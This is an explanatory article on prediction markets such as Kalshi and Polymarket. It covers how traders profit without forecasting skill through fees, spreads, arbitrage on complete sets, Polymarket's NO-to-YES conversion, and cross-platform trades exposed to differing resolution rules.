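# Profitable prediction-market strategies that need no forecasting skill

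## How does a prediction market pay its traders, and what counts as forecasting skill?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts, which pay out based on future events such as an election result or a central bank's rate cut. A YES contract pays $1 if the stated event happens and nothing otherwise, while a NO contract pays $1 if it does not happen. Two of the largest exchanges are Kalshi, which is regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, which holds its traders' money and contracts as tokens on a blockchain.

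Quite a lot of the profit in prediction markets comes from sources other than good forecasting. In the usual account, people who know something buy, their buying moves the price, and the price ends up as a decent estimate of the event's probability, so profit is the reward for forecasting well. Following the money through a single contract helps distinguish that kind of profit from the others.

### One contract, from first trade to payout

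*The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide to the regulation by the law firm Dechert, gives a hypothetical contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall on New York City on March 15, 2026. The buyer in Dechert's example pays $0.75. This section uses $0.74 instead, so that the example can use the order book (the list of standing offers, with their sizes) in Kalshi's help pages.

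In Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the highest bid for YES is $0.71, for 75,000 contracts, and the lowest ask is $0.74, for 5,010. The 3-cent gap is the spread, and the midpoint, 72.5 cents, is what people usually mean by "the market price". The same offers appear on the NO side as a bid at $0.26 for 5,010 contracts and an ask at $0.29 for 75,000. Exactly one of YES and NO will pay $1, so an offer to sell YES at $0.74 is also an offer to buy NO at $0.26. Kalshi's *Orderbook Responses* explains that its data feed lists only bids for this reason.

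Suppose Ben posted the $0.26 bid for NO some hours ago, which makes him the maker. Ana wants YES now and accepts his offer, which makes her the taker. She puts in $0.74 and he puts in $0.26, for a total of one dollar. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) describes how Polymarket splits that dollar into a new YES token and a new NO token and gives one to each buyer. Anyone who later holds both tokens can merge them back into a dollar. US exchanges also require full collateral, according to another law firm's survey, Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)*, so in both cases the money for every payout is in place before anyone knows the outcome.

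Then there are fees. Polymarket charges takers, and only takers, by the formula

$$\text{fee} = C \times \text{rate} \times p \times (1-p)$$

where C is the number of contracts and p the price. In dollars the fee peaks at 50 cents and shrinks toward both ends. The rate depends on the subject: 0.05 for sports and elections, 0.01 for weather, zero for geopolitics. If Ana buys 100 snow contracts at $0.74, she owes 19 cents. The Polymarket schedule that ran until November 20, 2026 had weather at 0.05, and the same purchase cost 96 cents. Kalshi's general taker fee has the same shape with a rate of 0.07, rounded up to the next cent, which would make $1.35. InGame (2026), a trade outlet that tracks these schedules, still had Kalshi's taker fee at 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract in September. Kalshi also charges makers in some markets, at a rate that InGame gives as 0.0175. None of these numbers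 looks like much. Many of the strategies in question earn a cent or two per contract, however, and at that scale the fee decides whether the strategy exists.

Ana can sell before the snow falls. On the evening of March 14, the weather forecast becomes more certain, the price rises, and she sells to Cleo at $0.85, gaining 11 cents before fees. The next day, 10 inches of snow fall. The exchange then decides the contract's resolution, the official ruling on whether the event happened, under the contract's written terms. On Polymarket, an oracle, a procedure for reporting outcomes to the blockchain, does this instead. Cleo collects $1 and gains 15 cents. Ben's NO contract is worthless, so he loses 26 cents.

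A trader's money stays in a position until the trader sells or the market is resolved. This capital lock-up matters little for a snowstorm next Tuesday but is a serious cost for an election two years away. If a trader pays $0.98 for a contract certain to pay $1, the return is about 2%, which is excellent over a week but worse than a 4% savings account over a year. Kalshi may reduce this cost. *A quick survey of prediction market fees*, by the Substack writer whirligigbear, reports that the exchange pays interest on a customer's whole balance, including open positions, but accounts of the terms differ.

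### Every profit has a payer

Ana made 11 cents, Cleo made 15, and Ben lost 26. These sum to zero, and would however many times the contract was traded, because the only money in the system is the dollar that the first two traders put in. Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish make this point in an essay that Andrew Gelman (2024) quotes in *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”*: "Every winner of a prediction market necessitates an equal and opposite loser." In a stock market, shareholders can all come out ahead because companies earn money and pass some of it on. Traders in event contracts as a group only break even before fees, and lose money once the exchange takes its fee.

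Subsidies change the sum slightly by adding money from outside the trades. They include interest on balances, where an exchange pays it, and liquidity rewards, which platforms pay traders for keeping offers posted near the midpoint. Maker rebates, by contrast, mostly move money between traders. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates* program pays part of each taker's fee to the maker on the other side of the trade, starting at $200,000 of weighted volume over 30 days. A maker on its fourth tier whose trades generate $100 in taker fees receives $15.

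Whitaker and Mazlish sort market participants into savers, who want to build wealth, gamblers, who want excitement, and sharps, who want to profit from superior analysis. Sharps make money because savers and gamblers will accept a slightly bad price for access to the market. Savers have little reason to join a zero-sum market. Gamblers do join, but they like quick results. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 bet on the winner of that year's Wimbledon, compared with £227,421 on a minor match already in play at the Napoli Cup. If they are right, the traders who fund everyone else's profits are concentrated in short-dated, entertaining markets, and a strategy that works there may not work on a question about 2030.

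Because of the zero-sum property, anyone who claims that a strategy earns money without forecasting should be able to say which traders lose that money and why those traders keep trading.

### Expected profit and the Brier score

Write q for the price Ana pays and p\* for the true probability of heavy snow. With probability p\* she gains 1 − q, and with probability 1 − p\* she loses q. Her expected profit per contract is

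$$p^*(1-q) - (1-p^*)\,q = p^* - q.$$

Buying at $0.74 when the true probability is 0.80 gives an expected profit of 6 cents before fees. The same formula justifies reading the price as a probability. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) note in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that a trader who believes the probability equals the price expects to make zero, and so has no reason to buy or sell. Earlier studies they cite found that real prices are well calibrated (events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time) and often better than polls or expert panels. Whitaker and Mazlish judge the markets only roughly as good as the best forecasters and poll averages.

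For larger trades, Gu and colleagues also subtract the liquidity loss. Only 5,010 contracts are on offer at $0.74, so if Ana wants 6,000 and the next offer is $0.76, the last 990 cost her an extra 2 cents each, or $19.80 in all.

Nobody ever observes p\*. Ana sees only whether it snows, and even if her 0.80 is exactly right, she loses her 74 cents one time in five. A short record of profit is therefore weak evidence of skill. With a 6-cent edge and swings that size, she would need about 180 independent bets of this kind before her average profit stood two standard errors above zero.

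Forecasters therefore have a second measure, one that does not involve trading. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not". Lower is better. If Ana said 0.80 and the snow came, her score is (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04. The midpoint of 0.725 scores about 0.076 on the same event, so she beat the market on that occasion. (Gu and colleagues add up the squared errors over all outcomes, which doubles the number for a yes/no question, and put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.) A forecaster who states a probability r can expect a score of

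$$(r - p^*)^2 + p^*(1-p^*).$$

The forecaster can't control the second part. The first part is smallest when r equals p\*, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A trader has a forecasting edge when their probability is closer to the truth than the market price at the same moment.

A trader's profit does not always reflect forecasting skill, even in a market with no fees and no spread. Gu and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 0.6, the price is 0.5, and a forecaster says 0.9. The forecaster is much further from the truth than the market is, with an excess Brier score of 0.09 against 0.01. But buying at 50 cents still has an expected profit of 10 cents a contract, because the forecast and the true probability are both above the price. An accurate forecaster can also lose money by sizing bets badly,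 which matters a great deal when AI systems do the trading.

### The substitution test

One way to tell whether a strategy's profit depends on a forecast is to replace the trader's own probability with the current market price. If the strategy still makes money, it needs no forecasting skill.

Ana's purchase fails the test. Using her own forecast of 0.80, she expects to make 6 cents, less a fee of 1.35 cents at Kalshi's rate. If the midpoint of 0.725 replaces her forecast, she pays 74 cents plus the fee for something worth 72.5 cents, and she expects to lose nearly 3 cents. The overconfident forecaster who said 0.9 fails too, because with 0.5 in its place there is no reason to buy. The test shows only whether a trade relied on a forecast, not how good the forecast was.

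Ben took the other side of the trade without relying on an opinion about snow. He bid 26 cents for NO when the NO midpoint was 27.5. If the midpoint is the right probability, he expects to make 1.5 cents for posting a bid and waiting. He may lose that gain because some of the people who accept his offers know more than he does or know it sooner, a loss traders call adverse selection.

Applied across the board, the test sorts the strategies into four groups.

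| Group | What the trader does | Who pays | With the market's probability written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payoff | Buys claims that together must pay more than they cost (arbitrage), or collects platform rewards | Traders with inconsistent offers; the platform | Still profits |
| Standing ready | Posts bids and asks and earns the spread | Takers in a hurry | Still profits, if adverse selection is small enough |
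| Speed | Trades on a public fact before the posted prices move | Makers with out-of-date offers | Borderline |
| Known bias | Buys or sells whole classes of contract that past data show to be mispriced | People who habitually overpay | Borderline |

Arbitrage is the clearest example of a strategy that needs no forecasting skill. When a full set of outcomes sells for less than its guaranteed payout, a trader can buy the set without knowing which outcome will occur. The snow book offers no such opportunity, because YES at $0.74 plus NO at $0.29 costs $1.03 for a guaranteed $1. Arbitrage still requires good software to find these sets before other traders do, and capital to hold them.

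It is harder to say whether speed counts as forecasting skill. Suppose a sensor reports the tenth inch of snow and the ask is still $0.74. A trader who buys in that second has, strictly speaking, a better probability than the market, close to 1 against 0.725, and would get a better Brier score. The trade shows no gain if it is valued at the stale price but looks excellent if it is valued at the price ten seconds later, when the offer has gone. The trader had the same public fact as everyone else and a faster connection. I would not want to call that forecasting, and Polymarket has tried to discourage it. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, it put a taker fee of up to about 3.15% on 50-cent contracts in its 15-minute crypto markets, more than the typical margin on such trades. The distinction is not always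 clear, though, because reading a long court ruling correctly in thirty seconds takes some judgment about what it implies as well as speed.

Known biases are borderline for another reason. If contracts priced at 5 cents come true only 3% of the time, a trader who sells every one of them without reading the question pays 95 cents for NO contracts worth 97 cents on average and makes about 2%. This trader knows something true about how people price long shots but nothing about the events. The rule's only input is the price, so in one sense the trader is already using the market's forecast. In another sense, the rule is itself a more accurate forecast, because it amounts to saying 3% wherever the market says 5%. If the test removes that correction, the profit disappears. The correction improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, which no ordinary comparison of forecasters would detect,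 though a trader would happily take the 2% return.

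## How can a trader lock in a profit on a single platform?

The snow market offers no certain profit, so a trader has to look for other groups of contracts that cost less than their guaranteed payout. Three identities give that payout.

### What a complete set pays

On a single question, either YES pays or NO pays:

$$Y + N = 1.$$

An election with n candidates usually appears as n separate questions ("Will candidate A win?" and so on), each with its own order book. If exactly one candidate can win, exactly one of the YES contracts pays:

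$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i = 1.$$

Each NO contract pays whenever its YES does not, so a full set of NO contracts pays

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - Y_i) = n - 1.$$

With three candidates, two of the three NO contracts pay, whoever wins.

Prices on Polymarket almost never break the rule that YES plus NO is worth a dollar. The two sides share one order book, as they do on Kalshi, so an offer to sell YES at $0.50 and an offer to sell NO at $0.47 would match each other before a third person could buy both. Polymarket's *Manage Positions* explains that anyone can also split a dollar into one YES and one NO token, so when a pair sells for more than a dollar, traders can create and sell pairs until the price falls. Gebele and colleagues rebuilt both sides of the book from 308 million messages in Polymarket's data feed over seven days in May 2026. The two sides mirrored each other exactly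 except for 20 isolated mismatches, which they attributed to faults in the feed. Candidates in the same race have separate order books with no such link between them, so a full set of YES contracts or of NO contracts can sell at the wrong total.

The totals hold only if the set covers every outcome. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* describes events that open with some named candidates, some slots reserved for latecomers ("Person A") and an "Other" outcome that covers everyone not named. When a newcomer takes over a reserved slot, "Other" shrinks. Polymarket advises traders to stick to the named outcomes, which is sensible for most people, but a trader who follows that advice can't buy a complete YES set and, even holding every named candidate, is betting that no outsider wins.

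### Three candidates for 95 cents

Suppose the lowest asks for YES on candidates A, B and C are $0.40, $0.33 and $0.22, and no one else can win. One of each costs $0.95 and pays $1, for a gain of 5 cents. At the 0.07 rate in Kalshi's general fee formula, a taker owes

$$0.07 \times (0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.33 \times 0.67 + 0.22 \times 0.78) = 0.07 \times 0.6327 \approx 0.044$$

per set. That takes 4.4 of the 5 cents. Kalshi's rounding makes small trades worse: a buyer of one set pays 2 cents three times and loses a cent overall. A buyer of 100 sets pays $95 plus $4.44 and gets back $100, making 56 cents on $99.44. A savings account at 4% earns that in 51 days, so capital lock-up rules out the trade if the election is much further off.

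Polymarket's fee rate for politics markets was 0.04 until November 20, 2026. At that rate, the fee is 2.5 cents, which leaves the trader 2.5 cents of the 5-cent profit. At the 0.05 rate that applies to elections after that date, the fee is 3.2 cents and the trader keeps 1.8 cents. In Polymarket's fee-free geopolitics markets, the trader keeps all 5 cents.

The fee on a whole set equals the rate times (Σp − Σp²), so at the same total price it is lower when one outcome is a strong favorite than when prices are spread evenly. Twenty candidates at 4.75 cents each also add up to $0.95, but the Kalshi fee on that set is 6.3 cents, which is more than the 5-cent gap, so the trade loses money. With one favorite at $0.90 and two others at $0.03 and $0.02, the fee is about 1 cent, which leaves a profit of about 4 cents.

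The three purchases are also separate orders. If the trader buys A and B but somebody else takes the offer on C, the next ask for C might be $0.30, and the set now costs $1.03. The trader can buy C anyway and lose 3 cents, or keep A and B and hope C doesn't win. Posting bids instead of accepting offers avoids Polymarket's fee but makes this problem worse, because the trader has to wait for other traders to accept all three bids.

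### Getting paid before the election

Now suppose the best bids for YES on A, B and C are $0.42, $0.36 and $0.27, which add up to $1.05, more than the $1 the three contracts will pay. A bid for YES at $0.42 is an offer of NO at $0.58, so the three NO contracts cost 0.58 + 0.64 + 0.73 = $1.95 and will pay $2. A trader could buy them and wait for the result to collect the money, but on Polymarket the trader can collect it sooner.

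Polymarket lets the holder of a NO token convert it into one YES token on every other outcome in the event. Its own example is the 2024 presidential election, where NO on "Other" becomes YES on Trump plus YES on Harris. If a trader holds NO on a group S of k outcomes, the identities above give

$$\sum_{i \in S} N_i = k - \sum_{i \in S} Y_i = (k-1) + \sum_{j \notin S} Y_j,$$

so the trader receives k − 1 dollars in cash and one YES on each remaining outcome. For NO on A and NO on B:

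| Winner | NO on A + NO on B | $1 + YES on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| C | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The trader can therefore make the same 5 cents in several ways. Buying all three NO contracts for $1.95 and converting them gives $2 at once. Buying NO on A and B for $1.22 and converting them gives $1 plus a YES on C, which sells for $0.27. Buying only NO on A for $0.58 and converting it gives YES on B and C, which sell for $0.63. The taker fee is the same each way, because p(1 − p) is the same for a YES and its NO, but the last way requires less than a third as much money upfront as the first.

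A smart contract called the NegRisk Adapter carries out the exchange, through a function that ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* calls convertPositions(). When a trader hands in NO on A and NO on B, two dollars of collateral back those tokens and the matching YES tokens. The Adapter creates a new YES/NO pair on C, gives the YES to the trader and retires all three NO tokens. Only YES tokens on A, B and C remain, and these can be redeemed for at most one dollar in total, so the Adapter pays out the other dollar.

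The Adapter has no function for converting YES into NO, so someone who bought the YES set for 95 cents holds claims that are certain to pay a dollar but still has to wait for resolution or sell them back into the market. Gebele and colleagues wrote a prototype of the missing function to see what stands in its way. It used about 63,000 more units of gas (the measure of computing work on a blockchain) than the existing function, whether the event had 5 outcomes or 196, so gas is not the obstacle. The reserved slots are a harder problem. When a trader converts NO into YES, the Adapter may hand over a YES on an empty slot, which is worthless and does no harm. The reverse function would hand over a NO on an empty slot, which is certain to pay a dollar because an empty slot cannot win, so the Adapter would be creating money out of nothing. Any reverse function therefore needs a final list of real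 outcomes, which Polymarket's contract does not keep.

On Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, a trader can chain together basic operations to go from YES to NO, but this temporarily requires some extra capital. Kalshi releases collateral when an account's positions cancel out, although the trader may then face limits on selling those positions.

If waiting for resolution is what deters arbitrageurs, YES sets on Polymarket should be too cheap more often than NO sets. Gebele and colleagues tested this with order-book data from sampled hours between April 14 and May 19, 2026, counting only gaps that remained after fees. They found 2,098 episodes on the YES side, where no conversion exists, and 36 on the NO side. In data from Polymarket's early years, when it used automated pools instead of an order book and had no conversion, mispricings were about equally common on both sides. The two periods also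 differ in trading volume and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of conversion, but a ratio of nearly 60 to 1 is hard to explain without the Adapter.

There is less evidence on how quickly gaps close. Of 624 episodes in the duration analysis, 366 lasted 50 minutes or more, essentially the whole hour in which they were observed. Presumably nearly all of these were on the YES side. Among the rest, the median was 16 seconds for 253 YES-side episodes and 8 seconds for just five NO-side episodes. So fewer than half of the episodes fit the popular picture of bots closing every gap within seconds. Many gaps stayed open, visible to everyone, because closing them meant tying up money until the event was over.

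### Markets linked by logic

Prices in two separate markets can also be inconsistent with each other. *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, a forum post by saguillo2000, Kiffer and colleagues, gives an example with two markets on the same election. In the market on the winner, YES on the Democrats costs $0.48. In the market on the winning margin, the three contracts for a Republican win (by 0–5, 5–10 and more than 10 points) cost $0.20, $0.10 and $0.10. Buying all four costs $0.88, and one of them pays $1 whichever party wins, so the trader gains 12 cents.

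Two contracts can offer a locked-in profit even if the only link between them is that one event implies the other. For example, a basketball team that wins by two or more points has also won the game. Suppose a trader buys YES on the favorite to win (the "moneyline" contract) and also buys the underdog's side of a 1.5-point spread, which pays unless the favorite wins by at least two. If the favorite wins by two or more, the moneyline pays $1. If it loses, the spread contract pays $1. If it wins by exactly one point, both pay. The trader therefore locks in a profit if the two contracts together cost less than $1, and makes an extra $1 if the favorite wins by exactly one.

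Finding these links is the hard part, since someone has to read the contracts and work out which combinations of outcomes are possible. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for this. Among markets tied to the US election of November 5, 2024, the model classified 46,360 pairs and marked 1,576 as dependent. An automatic check for a strict logical link cut these to 374, and the researchers kept 13 after reading them by hand. The model had confused the popular vote with the Electoral College and the Senate with the House, or had marked pairs that were merely correlated, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. It was a 32-billion-parameter open model, so its error rate is a poor guide to how well current systems would do. But whichever model a trader uses, trading a pair that is only correlated is still a bet.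 Among 2,267 pairs outside the election, the model found one dependent pair, which did not meet the strict definition.

Traders had exploited only a handful of the 13 pairs. Saguillo and colleagues list profits totaling about $95,000, including $60,000 from a single pair that linked the Republican margin of victory to the balance of power in Washington. Their search covered only pairs with the same topic and end date, so it would have missed looser connections.

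### How long the gaps last, and how much fits through them

The best real-time evidence on these trades comes from basketball. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) collected more than 75 million order-book snapshots from 173 games between February 4 and March 4, 2026. They first looked for single markets in which a trader could buy both sides for less than a dollar in total, or sell both for more. They found 37 episodes, but 30 of these came after the game had ended, when market makers had withdrawn and only stale orders remained. That left seven in 3,042 markets. With at most $100 staked on each, those seven would have earned $210 in total, most of it from spread markets.

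Those seven episodes had a median recorded duration of 3.6 seconds. This is an upper bound because Cheng and colleagues' software took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds to check every market once and counted each gap as lasting until the next check. The software also missed gaps that opened and closed between checks, so seven is a lower bound on the count. However, Gebele and colleagues suspect that same-market gaps of this kind are feed errors, since the two sides of the book are mirror images. Cheng and colleagues tried to guard against such errors by treating updates within half a second of each other as simultaneous. With only seven recorded cases, it makes little difference who is right.

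The moneyline–spread trade came up more often, 290 times excluding post-game cases, mostly in the closing minutes. The median in-game episode lasted 16 seconds, and the median return was about 1%. None of these trades won the double payout. In 77% of cases, there were too few contracts on offer to spend even $100, with an average of about 15 available. With the $100 cap, a trader who caught every episode in every game for a month would have made $560.

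The $560 estimate was already generous, and it assumes no fees, which was accurate for NBA games at the time. At Polymarket's present sports rate of 0.05, two legs near 50 cents cost about 2.5 cents in fees against a gain of 1 cent. The median trade now breaks even only when one leg costs less than about 10 cents. Prices do get that lopsided late in a game, so the strategy can still sometimes make a profit.

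### Forty million dollars or one million?

Saguillo and colleagues also estimated that traders had actually earned about $40 million on Polymarket between April 1, 2024 and April 1, 2025. Gebele and colleagues put the figure at $1.12 million, of which $1.086 million came through the Adapter and $32,000 from complete sets held to resolution. Their data covered a longer period, including events listed up to the end of 2025. For the same twelve months, they estimate $291,424, less than a hundredth of Saguillo and colleagues' figure.

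Both teams worked from the public record of trades on the blockchain. They disagree about which trades belong together.

| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on the same question | Counted ($10.6 million) | Left out |
| Sets across several outcomes | $29.0 million | All of the estimate |
| Time allowed between purchases | 950 blocks | 5 blocks before a conversion; 10 minutes for a set held to resolution |
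| Unlikely outcomes the trader did not buy | Allowed, at an estimated price | Not allowed |
| Evidence that the trader cashed in | Not needed; assumes holding to resolution | A recorded conversion, or a complete set |

The same-question trades account for about a quarter of the larger figure. saguillo2000 and colleagues write that Polymarket prices YES and NO separately, so a trader might find YES at $0.50 and NO at $0.47. If the two share one order book, nobody can take both offers at once, and a trader who ends up with a pair for less than $1 must have bought the two contracts at different times. Market makers do this routinely. In the snow market, someone who bids $0.71 for YES and $0.26 for NO, and has both bids filled within the time window, pays $0.97 for contracts worth $1. The wider method records the 3-cent difference as arbitrage, but a market maker would call it the spread, earned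 while exposed to a change in the weather forecast between the two trades.

Saguillo and colleagues report that one account made $58,983 on a single trade by buying both YES and NO for less than 2 cents each. Offers that low cannot be open on both sides at the same time. Either the price swung from one extreme to the other, or the book was so empty that two sellers in turn accepted the account's very low bids. In both cases, the account could not have locked in the profit at once by accepting existing offers.

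For sets across several outcomes, the time window matters just as much. Saguillo and colleagues equate 950 blocks with about an hour, but at the two seconds per block that Gebele and colleagues use, it is closer to half an hour. On an election night, someone who buys candidate A, changes their mind after a speech and buys B and C more cheaply within that window will look like an arbitrageur. So will someone who buys the three favorites for $0.94 and skips seven outsiders priced at 3 cents in total, although that trader loses everything if an outsider wins. The forum post acknowledges that the $40 million is an upper bound on what traders actually made. In a reply, a reader who tried to reproduce the multi-outcome results reported much lower profits per dollar.

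The smaller estimate leaves out some profits and values others generously. It doesn't count a trader who took 20 seconds to collect the NO contracts before converting them, or one who sold a cheap YES set once prices recovered. Gebele and colleagues also removed 75 conversions that three addresses made within seven minutes on December 12, 2025, with an estimated profit of $381,748, because the pattern looked like related accounts passing money to each other. But only $205,531 of the conversion profit came from full NO sets turned straight into cash. The rest depends on the value of the returned YES tokens. If the trader had not sold them within about five minutes, the researchers valued them at an estimated ask price, which is somewhat generous.

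Neither paper separates the effect of the time window from the effect of the missing outcomes, so nobody yet knows how the remaining $29 million divides between slow arbitrage and ordinary trading. The strict count is a much better estimate than $40 million of the profit traders lock in at the moment of purchase. It probably misses a lot, perhaps several times what it counts, but it would have to miss 99% of the total for the $40 million to be right.

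### Who collects the money

Gebele and colleagues attribute about 75% of the conversion profit to ten addresses. In the wider count by Saguillo and colleagues, the top ten accounts made $8.2 million, around a fifth of the total, and the leader made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions. The wider count includes thousands of ordinary traders, which would explain the specialists' smaller share. Two of the ten accounts made only about 200 transactions each, with an average profit of more than $2,000, which does not look much like a bot making tiny profits on many trades.

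The specialists seem to be competing much of the profit away. The median conversion earned about $1 through July 2024, about 20 cents during late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Losing conversions became more common in late 2024 and 2025. By then, most conversions included at least one order that the trader had posted in advance instead of accepting someone else's offer, so the arbitrageurs were increasingly also acting as market makers.

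## How do traders profit from price differences between platforms?

Two platforms often list the same question, but their order books are separate. If Kalshi's users think an event is more likely than Polymarket's users do, a trader can buy NO on Kalshi and YES on Polymarket to hold a complete set across the two exchanges.

### One event, two purchases

Suppose a YES contract costs $0.62 on platform A and a NO contract on the same event costs $0.34 on platform B. A trader who buys both pays $0.96. If both platforms rule the same way on whether the event happened, one contract pays $1 and the other pays nothing, so the trader makes $0.04 without having to predict the outcome.

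But each platform makes its own ruling, so there are four cases:

| A's ruling (trader holds YES) | B's ruling (trader holds NO) | Payout | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | Happened | $1 | +$0.04 |
| Did not happen | Did not happen | $1 | +$0.04 |
| Happened | Did not happen | $2 | +$1.04 |
| Did not happen | Happened | $0 | −$0.96 |

Write d for the probability of the last row and b for the probability of the lucky row above it. The expected profit before fees is

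$$(1 - d + b) - 0.96 = 0.04 - d + b.$$

If b is zero, a 4% chance of the costly disagreement reduces the average profit to zero. In 100 such trades, 96 wins of 4 cents bring in $3.84, and four losses of 96 cents cost $3.84.

If A is Kalshi, B is Polymarket and the event is a sports match, the trader pays Kalshi's general taker fee of 1.65 cents on the YES and a Polymarket fee of 1.12 cents on the NO. These fees reduce the 4-cent margin to 1.23 cents, so the trader only breaks even if the platforms settle the event differently and both contracts lose once in about 81 trades.

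### Two rulings on one halftime show

Kalshi decides the outcomes of its own contracts, while people can dispute the answers proposed to Polymarket's oracle. Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *Two Models of Event Finality* that two contracts can end with the same answer and still be different claims, because they would have paid differently in situations that never arose. The contracts may differ in their thresholds, time zones, postponement rules, or which source prevails when two conflict.

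In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket settled contracts on the same event differently. Both had a contract on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show, and she danced on stage during it. Polymarket's terms, which the newsletter Event Horizon (2026) reprinted, required only that she "performs live and in person". Under Kalshi's rules, dancing in the background did not count. A Kalshi spokesperson said in CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) that she was dancing and mouthing words but that it was unclear whether she was singing. Kalshi declared no winner and paid out at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO. Polymarket paid YES holders the full dollar, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

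A trader who had paid a total of 96 cents for YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket got back 26 cents, while a trader with the opposite pair got back $1.74. The table above doesn't cover either result because it includes only cases where each platform settles the contract as either YES or NO.

The price gap after the show was misleading. Kalshi's YES stood at 26 cents while Polymarket's market was heading toward a YES ruling. If NO on Polymarket cost, say, 20 cents at that point, buying it together with Kalshi's YES cost 46 cents and looked like a way to double one's money, but the pair paid only 26 cents. Traders on each platform had priced in how that platform was likely to rule, so the gap reflected a real difference between the two contracts.

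A few weeks later, Kalshi and Polymarket again resolved similar markets differently, this time after the death of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Kalshi's market was titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" Under its rules, quoted in Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, the exchange would pay both sides based on the last price before his death if he left office solely because he died. Kalshi did so, at 39.5 cents for YES according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution*, while Polymarket resolved its market to "yes". Finance Magnates' *US Military Action Against Iran Exposes Split Between Polymarket and Kalshi* reports that Kalshi's chief executive said the clause had been in the exchange's CFTC filings and on the market page from the start. A careful reader of the rules could have foreseen this difference, but the Cardi B ruling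 was harder to predict because it depended on what a performance is and whether anyone could tell that she was singing.

Platforms sometimes use different sources to settle similar markets. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, found that Kalshi settles its market on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses readings from LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures.

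### Buying the broader YES

A difference in rules can also work in the trader's favor. In the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket paid based on which candidate the TV networks and news agencies declared the winner, and Kalshi paid based on who was inaugurated. Gebele and Matthes assume that anyone inaugurated would first have been declared the winner, but that a declared winner might never take office. On that assumption, a trader who bought one YES share on Trump at Polymarket and one NO share on Trump at Kalshi would collect at least $1, and $2 if the media called the race for Trump and someone else was inaugurated.

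The opposite pair, YES at Kalshi and NO at Polymarket, pays nothing in that last case. When YES is more expensive at Polymarket than at Kalshi, only this riskier pair is cheap, and part of the price gap is the value of the extra case that Polymarket's YES covers. Even the safer pair carries some risk, as Gebele and Matthes concede in a footnote, because a candidate whom the media had declared the loser could conceivably still take office.

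The estimated gap between Polymarket and Kalshi before the election-night call averaged about 3 cents after trading costs and at times reached 7 cents. The annual return on that gap ranges from single digits to several hundred percent, depending on whether the money comes back on election night or in January. With the safe pair, a Trump YES on Polymarket and a Trump NO on Kalshi, the trader risked waiting until January only if Trump lost. When he won, the Polymarket contract paid and the Kalshi contract became worthless. If he had lost, the trader could have held the Kalshi NO until the inauguration or sold it for slightly less than a dollar.

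### Money, timing and access

Traders can't get an early payout across platforms as they can for NO sets on Polymarket, so the trader in the first example has to keep $0.62 at A and $0.34 at B until both have ruled. If that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a pair that pays $1 in four years is worth buying only below 85 cents. Four years before the 2028 election, a 14-cent gap could therefore stay open because buying the pair would return less than 4% a year.

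In mid-2025, Polymarket began paying a 4% annual reward on positions in selected long-dated political markets, according to *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (Shabashev, 2025). The reward partly offsets the cost of tying up money in the Polymarket half of a cross-platform trade.

Settlement also leaves all the money on one platform. If a trader holds 1,000 pairs and the ruling is YES, the account at A has $1,000 and the account at B is empty, so the trader has to move money before starting again. That takes minutes on a blockchain but can take days at a sportsbook. If the two prices come together before the ruling, traders can sell both halves early, but they then pay spreads and possibly fees a second time.

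As with the three-candidate set, the trader may buy one half before the price of the other moves. Shabashev describes a common way to manage this risk. The trader posts a bid for NO at 0.48 on the less active platform. When someone accepts it, the trader immediately buys YES at 0.51 on the busier platform, for a total of 0.99. The trader makes the one-cent profit only if the busier platform has enough contracts on offer at 0.51, so the trader should post the bid only when the expected margin comfortably exceeds the likely slippage.

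Some traders can't legally hold both sides of the trade. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) notes that Kalshi requires named accounts and limits position sizes, while Polymarket's global site is pseudonymous. Polymarket's US app had only one Super Bowl market, on which team would win. The Cardi B contract was on the international site, according to Front Office Sports (2026), so an American limited to the app couldn't trade on the price gap.

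### How large are the gaps?

In the broadest measurement, Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 non-sports events from ten platforms between 2018 and August 2025. For each event, software found the 20 most similar descriptions on other platforms, and a language model then compared the rules of each pair. In human checks, fewer than 2% of the matches were false. About 6% of the events matched a market on another platform that made the same claim or a broader or narrower one.

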